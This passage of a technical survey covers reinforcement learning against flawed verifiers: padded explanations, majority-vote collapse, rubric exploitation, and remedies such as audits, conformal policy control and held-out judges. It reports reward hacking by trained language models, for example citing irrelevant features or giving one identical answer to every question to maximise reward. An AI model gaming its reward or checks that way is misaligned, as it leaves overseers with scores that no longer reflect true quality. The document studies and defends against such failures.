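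The panel is not ground truth, and the experiments used only one training run for each setting. The experiments also produced a warning signal that does not need a panel. The researchers put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising until around the end.

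This is compatible with Moya and colleagues' propositions, which rule out a guarantee for every possible truth but allow a signal to work in particular cases. The policy probably understood the rubrics better than the weak verifier applied them. If the policy misread them the same way the verifier did, the signal might miss the problem.

### Flawed checks when the truth is known

Most experiments on flawed rewards estimate the true quality of an output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute it exactly. The task is to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action. There are 124,416 possible situations, each with ten features, such as the user's role or the tool involved. The program checks every situation to find the smallest sets of features that settle the decision. An explanation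 scores well if it cites those features and no others.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against different flawed versions of this score. Before training, they estimated how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations, using test explanations that included padded and irrelevant ones. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table lists two final scores, each comes from a separate run.

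| What the reward measures | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The exact score, but with some similar features treated as one | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| The exact score, but each feature misread 5% of the time | 4% | 0.821 |
| The same, misread 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, misread 30% of the time | 31% | 0.641 |
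| Whether the explanation cites the features that matter, ignoring extras | 13% | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 50% | 0.714 |

Under the two rewards that did not penalize extra features, the model learned to cite features that did not matter. In one explanation it cited eight features when only three mattered. The reward for citing enough features reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. A developer without the true score could not have detected this drop from that reward.

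Rewarding only the decision failed in another way. The model almost always stated the right decision, so nearly every explanation got the full reward. Group-relative training gets no signal from explanations with equal rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing. Random misreadings didn't produce padding, but they obscured much of the signal. At a 15 percent error rate per feature, about 80 percent of explanations have at least one of their ten features misread.

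Several flawed rewards did little or no harm. A verifier using an outdated policy that lacked one rule gave scores that were much too low, yet the model's true score reached 0.875 and 0.840. When a language model extracted the cited features, the true score reached 0.865. The scores from these rewards were too high or too low, but they mostly ranked explanations correctly, and group-relative training depends mainly on the ranking. Snuba's test compares average accuracies, so it could reject a reward with a harmless shift in level and accept one with a few exploitable mistakes.

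Arunkumar and colleagues found that the loss in true score was roughly proportional to the rate of wrong preferences times the share of steps with any signal. The loss was 2.3 times as steep for rewards that overrated explanations as for those that underrated them. The pattern partly held when they repeated the experiments with other software and a second model. Rewarding sufficient features did damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage exceeded sampling error. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference.

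The check before training was informative because the test explanations already included padding. An old seed set can be just as informative if someone guesses what training will favour and adds examples of it.

### Rewards from a model's own majority vote

Some training methods use no verifier. *TTRL* (2025) describes one that samples many answers to a question from the model being trained, takes the most common answer as the label, and rewards every answer that matches it.

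In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model, sampling 32 answers to each question. With two of the three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on separate competition problems was essentially the same as when it was trained with true answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

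That answer earns the maximum reward because the samples always agree. It is also the useless solution that Collins and Singer met in 1999.

Even without a total collapse, the vote can reinforce a mistake. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the right answer 35 percent of the time, and various other answers otherwise. The right answer wins the vote about a third of the time with 32 samples but about 3 percent of the time with 1,000, so taking more samples makes the label more likely to be wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on this reward drives the model towards its own most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right.

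In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources of error in this example. Their method reduces the damage from having few samples. The other source is a wrong answer that is also the model's most probable one, which is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

The results also depend on the model, because the majority answer is a useful label only if the model already tends to reach right answers through sound reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting helped only models with specialised mathematical training. A general 3-billion-parameter model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model that had not benefited from majority voting did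 so after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

### When majority voting stays sound

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to take fixed labels from the original model's votes, so that the policy couldn't change a label by agreeing with itself. Accuracy was comparable to that of training with changing labels. Another way was to train on only the easiest third of the questions, where the majority is more often right. These questions could be picked without true answers, by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

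Training on a very small set was also stable. With 30 competition problems, the model's samples soon agreed on nearly every problem. Once all the samples for a problem agree, no answer scores above average, so training stops changing the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that small datasets prevent collapse. With a large set, training keeps rewarding greater agreement on new questions, and giving the same answer to every question becomes an easy way to get that reward.

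A few true answers help too. Shafayat and colleagues could find a good point to stop training by holding out 1 percent of the training questions for validation. In *DE-Venus*, some configurations that used true answers for 10 percent of the questions and generated supervision for the rest did better than training with true answers for every question.

A different model can also supply the reward. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a response for being predictable to a separate language model. The policy can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, and training improved small models from four families. But the policy could learn to imitate the second model's style or mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no sign of this, though they didn't test long training runs.

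### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Majority voting can work well even when many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that each training step adds up the updates from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if many other wrong labels change the parameters in the same direction.

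If random errors flip each true reward independently with probability e, the expected update is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. With e at 0.3, it is 40 percent as large but points in the same direction. The same factor appears in the algebra of label models as 2α − 1.

Errors that follow a shared rule are very different. Wilson and colleagues compared random flips with flips that depended on length, which hit the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update lined up with the correct one, after a correction for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means that the update points away from it. (The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

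| Rewards flipped | At random | By a shared rule about length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting gave 0.997 even though 7.5 percent of the rewards were wrong, because its errors differed from question to question. The errors of generated heuristics are probably more like those in the last column, since a threshold on length or a list of keywords tends to err in the same way on every prompt. A heuristic that is wrong 20 percent of the time could therefore do far more damage than a majority vote with the same error rate.

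The cancellation is also imperfect over a whole run. In training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. After 20 steps with majority-vote rewards, the majority of 64 answers was right on 77 percent of test problems, up from 75 percent before training. With true rewards, it was right on 85 percent. Doubling the batch size did not close an earlier gap of this kind. The randomness of the majority-vote model's outputs also began to rise sharply after step 15. Wilson and colleagues didn't study what happened next, but Shafayat and colleagues' model produced almost random text after it collapsed.

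## Ways to keep a guarantee while the data move, 2022 to 2026

Testing a heuristic shows how accurate it is only on outputs like those tested. Once training has changed the model's outputs, a developer can either collect trusted labels for some of the new ones or rely on an assumption that connects them to the old labels.

| Remedy | Main assumption | What it guarantees | New trusted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
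| Re-test heuristics on current outputs | the new labels are right | each heuristic's accuracy, within a margin | about 150 for one test, 6,000 for 20 tests |
| Correct the training with audits | audits reach every kind of accepted error | a falling share of errors, in idealised training | 72 in one small experiment |
| Estimate accuracy from recent votes | heuristics beat chance and err independently | close to the best estimate the votes allow | none |
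| Reweight old labels | the old policy sometimes produced what the new one produces | a limit on average error | labels on earlier policies' outputs |
| Limit the policy's movement | the starting policy makes few errors | a ceiling on errors | enough to test the starting policy |
| Watch a held-out verifier | it doesn't share the training verifier's mistakes | nothing | none |
| Rewrite the checks during training | the new checks remove more mistakes than they add | nothing | depends on who supplies the corrections |

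### What fresh audits cost

An audit is a trusted correctness label for an output chosen during training. Auditing random outputs of the current model is the most direct way to re-test a heuristic, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the price. With N audits, the chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by s or more is at most exp(−2Ns²). To keep that chance at 5 percent for a shortfall of 0.1,

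N = log(20) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 150

Over 20 rounds of training, the union bound allows each round a 0.25 percent chance of failure. N is then log(400)/0.02, or about 300 audited outputs per round and 6,000 in total. The heuristic must have labelled all of these. If it labels 30 percent of the model's outputs, the model has to produce about 1,000 per round to supply 300, but the other 700 need no audit.

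The formula limits the risk of missing a shortfall but not the risk of a false alarm. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many audits accurate heuristics need, so 150 can be enough to limit both risks. Suppose a heuristic used to be right 90 percent of the time and may now be right only 80 percent. Raising an alarm when fewer than 129 of 150 votes are right keeps the chance of each kind of error below about 5 percent.

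Large failures take far fewer audits to detect. In the two-region example, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.42, and 31 audits would be enough to detect a fall of that size with both risks at 5 percent.

### Correcting the training with audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training. Let r be the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to raise the verifier's acceptance rate fastest. Let a be the direction that would raise the total probability of accepted errors fastest. Ordinary training moves along r. Subtracting a multiple of a would make errors rarer, but it could also make correct responses rarer, because all responses share the same parameters. So the method first removes the part of a that lies along r:

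a′ = a − (a·r / r·r) r

Training then moves along r − μa′, where μ sets the strength of the correction. Because a′ is perpendicular to r, the correction doesn't slow the growth in acceptance at that moment. Since the analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, any probability the correction removes from errors goes to correct responses.

By Theorem 5.1, errors become rarer and correct responses more common whenever μ|a′|² is greater than a·r, which means that the correction outweighs the reward's push towards errors. The theorem also bounds q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, at time t:

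q(t) ≤ q(0) exp(−kt) + (D/4k)(1 − exp(−kt))

Here D is the greatest pressure towards errors during training, and k is the correction's minimum strength. The effect of the initial errors fades, and the bound approaches D/(4k). If D is 1 and k is 5, this limit is 5 percent. A developer doesn't know D or k in advance. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a fixed verifier, and audits that cover every accepted error the policy makes.

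One can audit a random share of accepted responses and give the errors found more weight. If a quarter are audited, each error counts four times. This gives the right direction on average, but any single batch may be misleading.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on their digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had ended with 2.2 percent of responses correct. Each run sampled 320 responses over 20 rounds.

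| Correction | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a′ | all (about 293 audits) | 97.2% |
| With a′ | a quarter (about 72 audits) | 95.2% |
| With a, unprojected | all | 98.4% |
| With a, unprojected | a quarter | 96.1% |

The audits clearly helped. Removing the part along r sped up learning but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, 85 percent of responses were correct with a′ and 66 percent with a.

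This test was favourable because more than half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, so even a few audits found many errors. If only 1 percent of accepted responses were wrong, 72 random audits would find no errors about half the time. In simulations with a fixed set of audited responses, errors stayed common when the set covered only a small part of them.

The correction needs far fewer labels than 20 rounds of testing because a rough direction is enough. It doesn't estimate how accurate any heuristic is, so a developer who wants that estimate still has to run the test.

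### How far back to look

A label model can also follow changes in accuracy without any trusted labels. Old votes provide more data but may reflect accuracies that no longer hold. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, choose how far back to look as follows:

1. Measure how often each pair of heuristics agrees on the most recent example, then on the last two, four, eight, and so on.
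2. Each time the window doubles, compare the new agreement rates with the previous ones.
3. If they differ by more than sampling error would explain, stop and keep the shorter window.
4. Estimate each heuristic's accuracy from the agreements in that window, using the three-way formula from data programming.

With three heuristics and the settings used in the experiments, the search stops only if the agreement rates over the last 1,024 and the last 2,048 examples differ by about 6 percentage points or more.

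Theorem 5.2 bounds the largest error in the estimated accuracies by a constant times

(1/τ²) × min over r of [√(log(nm/δ)/r) + drift(r)]

Here r is the window length, n the number of heuristics, m the number of windows the method may try, and δ the chance of failure. Drift(r) is the sum, over the steps in the window, of the largest change in any heuristic's accuracy. The method therefore does nearly as well as it would if the best window were known. Every heuristic must be right with probability at least 1/2 + τ, and the heuristics' errors must be independent given the true label.

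The 1/τ² factor can make the guarantee very loose. An error of 0.01 in the average product of two votes allows an error of up to 2.5 × 0.01/τ² in the accuracies. Even if every heuristic is at least 80 percent accurate, this bound is 0.28. Abstentions make it worse because the method replaces them with random votes. A heuristic that is right 90 percent of the time but labels only 30 percent of examples is then right 62 percent of the time.

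In a test on video of tennis matches, the method was about as accurate as the best fixed window, which nobody could have picked without true labels.

The proof allows accuracy to change for any reason, but it assumes that each example is independent of the earlier ones, so it does not directly cover drift caused by the learner. A policy's outputs violate this assumption because earlier outputs and their rewards shape the policy that produces later ones. Mazzetto and colleagues distinguish their setting from reinforcement learning for a similar reason. A version of the proof may still apply, because outputs within one round come from a fixed policy and are independent given the past.

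The assumption that heuristics beat chance is a more serious obstacle. In the two-region example, the agreement rate never changes, so the method would not shorten its window and would miss the fall in accuracy.

### Reweighting the labels one already has

Old labels can still be useful if each one is weighted by the probability of its output under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose padded answers made up 5 percent of 100 labelled outputs and make up 60 percent of current ones. Each labelled padded answer then counts 12 times and every other output about 0.4 times. In the two-region example, this weighting would lower the measured accuracy to its true value. However, it also makes the measurement noisier, because five labels carry 60 percent of the weight. The 100 weighted labels are only about as informative as 14 labels on current outputs.

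Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, turned this idea into a guarantee for protein design. A model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones that it predicts will be better, so the new proteins depend on the training data. They call this dependence feedback covariate shift. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which gives each new example a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. It decides whether to include a label by comparing how badly that label fits the new example with how badly the known labels fit theirs.

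Their version weights the known examples by the ratio of probabilities. The training data influence which proteins the model proposes, so the weight for each known protein uses the proposals the model would have made if that protein and the new one had swapped places. The set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, for any prediction model and any number of training examples.

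The guarantee requires that the probabilities of both the old and the new inputs are known, that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, and that the old process had some chance of producing whatever the new one produces (overlap). Protein designers often choose both distributions themselves, so they know the probabilities. A language model's probabilities can also be computed, but the ratios of new to old probabilities can be enormous. If each of a response's 500 tokens becomes 2 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 20,000 times as likely.

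*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to choose a policy. The method starts from a safe policy, whose error rate is already acceptable, and an optimised one that nobody has tested. It combines them by giving each output its probability under the optimised policy, but no more than a set multiple of its probability under the safe policy, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. It raises the multiple step by step. At each step it computes the weighted error on labelled outputs from earlier policies and adds an allowance for the worst possible next output. It stops before the total exceeds the user's limit.

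The expected error is then at most the limit plus a term that is small if replacing one labelled output would barely change the cap. In a test with synthetic sequences built to resemble biomolecules, over 80 percent of the uncontrolled policy's outputs soon broke the constraints. The method kept that share near the chosen limit. With loose limits, it found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials. For generated heuristics, an error would be a bad output with a merged label of good, so the method would need trusted labels on the earlier outputs.

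Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out two gaps in this guarantee. First, it requires exact weights, which take too much computation, and no theory connects it to the approximations used in practice. Second, it holds only on average, so an average error of 10 percent could mean no errors in nine training runs and only errors in the tenth. Their method adds a safety margin that covers all candidate policies at once, and limits the chance that the chosen policy's error is too high. This new guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and it too needs a safe policy to fall back on.

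### Limits on how far the policy may move

Many training systems penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before training. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, K, which is zero when the two policies are identical. Moya and colleagues show what such a limit can guarantee:

|accepted errors now − accepted errors under the reference| ≤ √(K/2)

Both quantities are shares of all responses. If K is 0.02, the share of accepted errors can change by at most 10 percentage points. If K is 0.5, it can change by up to 50 points, which is a very loose limit. The bound restricts the size of the change but not its direction, so errors can still increase within the limit. It also doesn't reveal errors that the reference already makes. The same inequality applies to correct responses, so a limit tight enough to prevent a large increase in errors also prevents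 a large improvement.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes a related approach to controlling physical systems. It starts from a threshold that is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. For the next policy, it adds a margin for how much the change of policy could alter the measured errors. This works if one can bound that effect, which would be hard for a keyword heuristic because a small change in wording can turn it from right to wrong.

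### Changing the checks during training

When training exploits a flaw in a check, the obvious response is to fix the check. *No Free Checker* describes robot systems in which people help do this. In PEBBLE, people compare pieces of robot behaviour, a reward model learns from their choices, and the system rescores its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. In HIL-SERL, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the corrections become training data. HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. In both systems, the corrections come from people who can see what the current policy does.

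Without fresh human judgements, the policy and the evaluator may adapt to each other. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the two often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Suppose a developer retrains an evaluator on outputs that passed the current checks. If the checks pass padded answers, the evaluator learns to treat padding as a sign of quality, and the policy pads more. The two agree more often while the answers get worse, much as NELL's early mistakes led to new ones.

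Rubrics can change during training without anyone writing new criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method called Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some of a rubric's criteria at every step so that the policy doesn't keep optimising against the same list. This may make it harder to exploit one badly worded criterion. But it can't add a missing criterion, such as a penalty for excessive length, and it won't help if the verifier makes the same kind of mistake on every criterion. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, but repairs made in advance can't cover every flaw that the policy will find.

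New heuristics also need new tests. If a system adds five heuristics in each of 20 rounds and tests each once, the Hoeffding formula requires about 380 audits per heuristic instead of 150. The developer must also keep those audits separate from the labels used to write the heuristics, or the problem with Snuba's seed set will recur.

### Held-out verifiers

A verifier not used in training can show whether the policy is exploiting the training verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for their panel, each from a different developer, to reduce the influence of any one model's biases. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a widening gap between their scores as the warning sign, because a constant bias in either judge would not change the gap.

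A simple model shows what this can't detect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the effect of the judge's biases, and noise. Subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels the true quality, and the average gap is then

bias of the training judge − bias of the held-out judge

If training exploits a bias that both judges share, both terms rise together and the gap stays the same. Two judges that use the same rubric will also miss the same omissions, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did.

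A held-out verifier can run without trusted labels, but developers need some to tell which biases it shares. It also becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar outputs

When a conformal set for a yes-or-no question contains both answers, the sensible response is to abstain. Reweighting automatically produces such sets for unfamiliar outputs, because if a new output has more than a share α of the total weight, its set must contain every possible label. With 100 labelled outputs of weight 1 each and α at 0.1, this happens once the new output's weight exceeds about 11.

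Coverage falls as the policy moves away from the labelled outputs. Abstaining is safer than giving confident wrong labels, provided that abstentions don't earn an attractive reward, and it also identifies outputs worth auditing. ThriftyDAgger, a robot system in *No Free Checker*, asks a person for help when a situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, within a fixed budget of interventions.

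Abstaining on unfamiliar outputs doesn't help when a heuristic is wrong about a kind of answer that has been common since the start. The conformal guarantee is compatible with such errors because it holds only on average over all outputs. A 10 percent error rate could consist of one kind of output that is always mislabelled.

### When nobody can audit the new outputs

For some tasks, the new outputs may be too hard for anyone to judge, which would make re-testing and audit correction impossible. Reweighting can still use the labels people gave to an earlier policy's outputs, but only if those outputs resemble the new ones. It cannot make up for missing labels if people skipped the hardest outputs.

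Developers can still compute vote-based estimates and run held-out verifiers, but they can no longer check that the heuristics beat chance on the new outputs or that the verifiers make different mistakes. *No Free Checker* found a similar trade-off across roughly 150 verifiers for robots: the easier a judgement is to obtain, the less a high score reveals about the task. A model's own uncertainty, for example, takes almost no effort to measure but is only indirectly related to whether the robot succeeded.

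Limiting how far training can move the policy still gives a guarantee, as long as people can audit the starting policy. If they check 3,000 of its outputs at random and find no serious errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that such errors make up less than 1 in 1,000 outputs. If training is not allowed to make any output more than ten times as likely as before, serious errors will then stay below 1 in 100. But the same limit also keeps a brilliant answer that the starting policy gives once in 1,000 attempts from becoming more common than 1 in 100, and such answers may be the reason for training the model.
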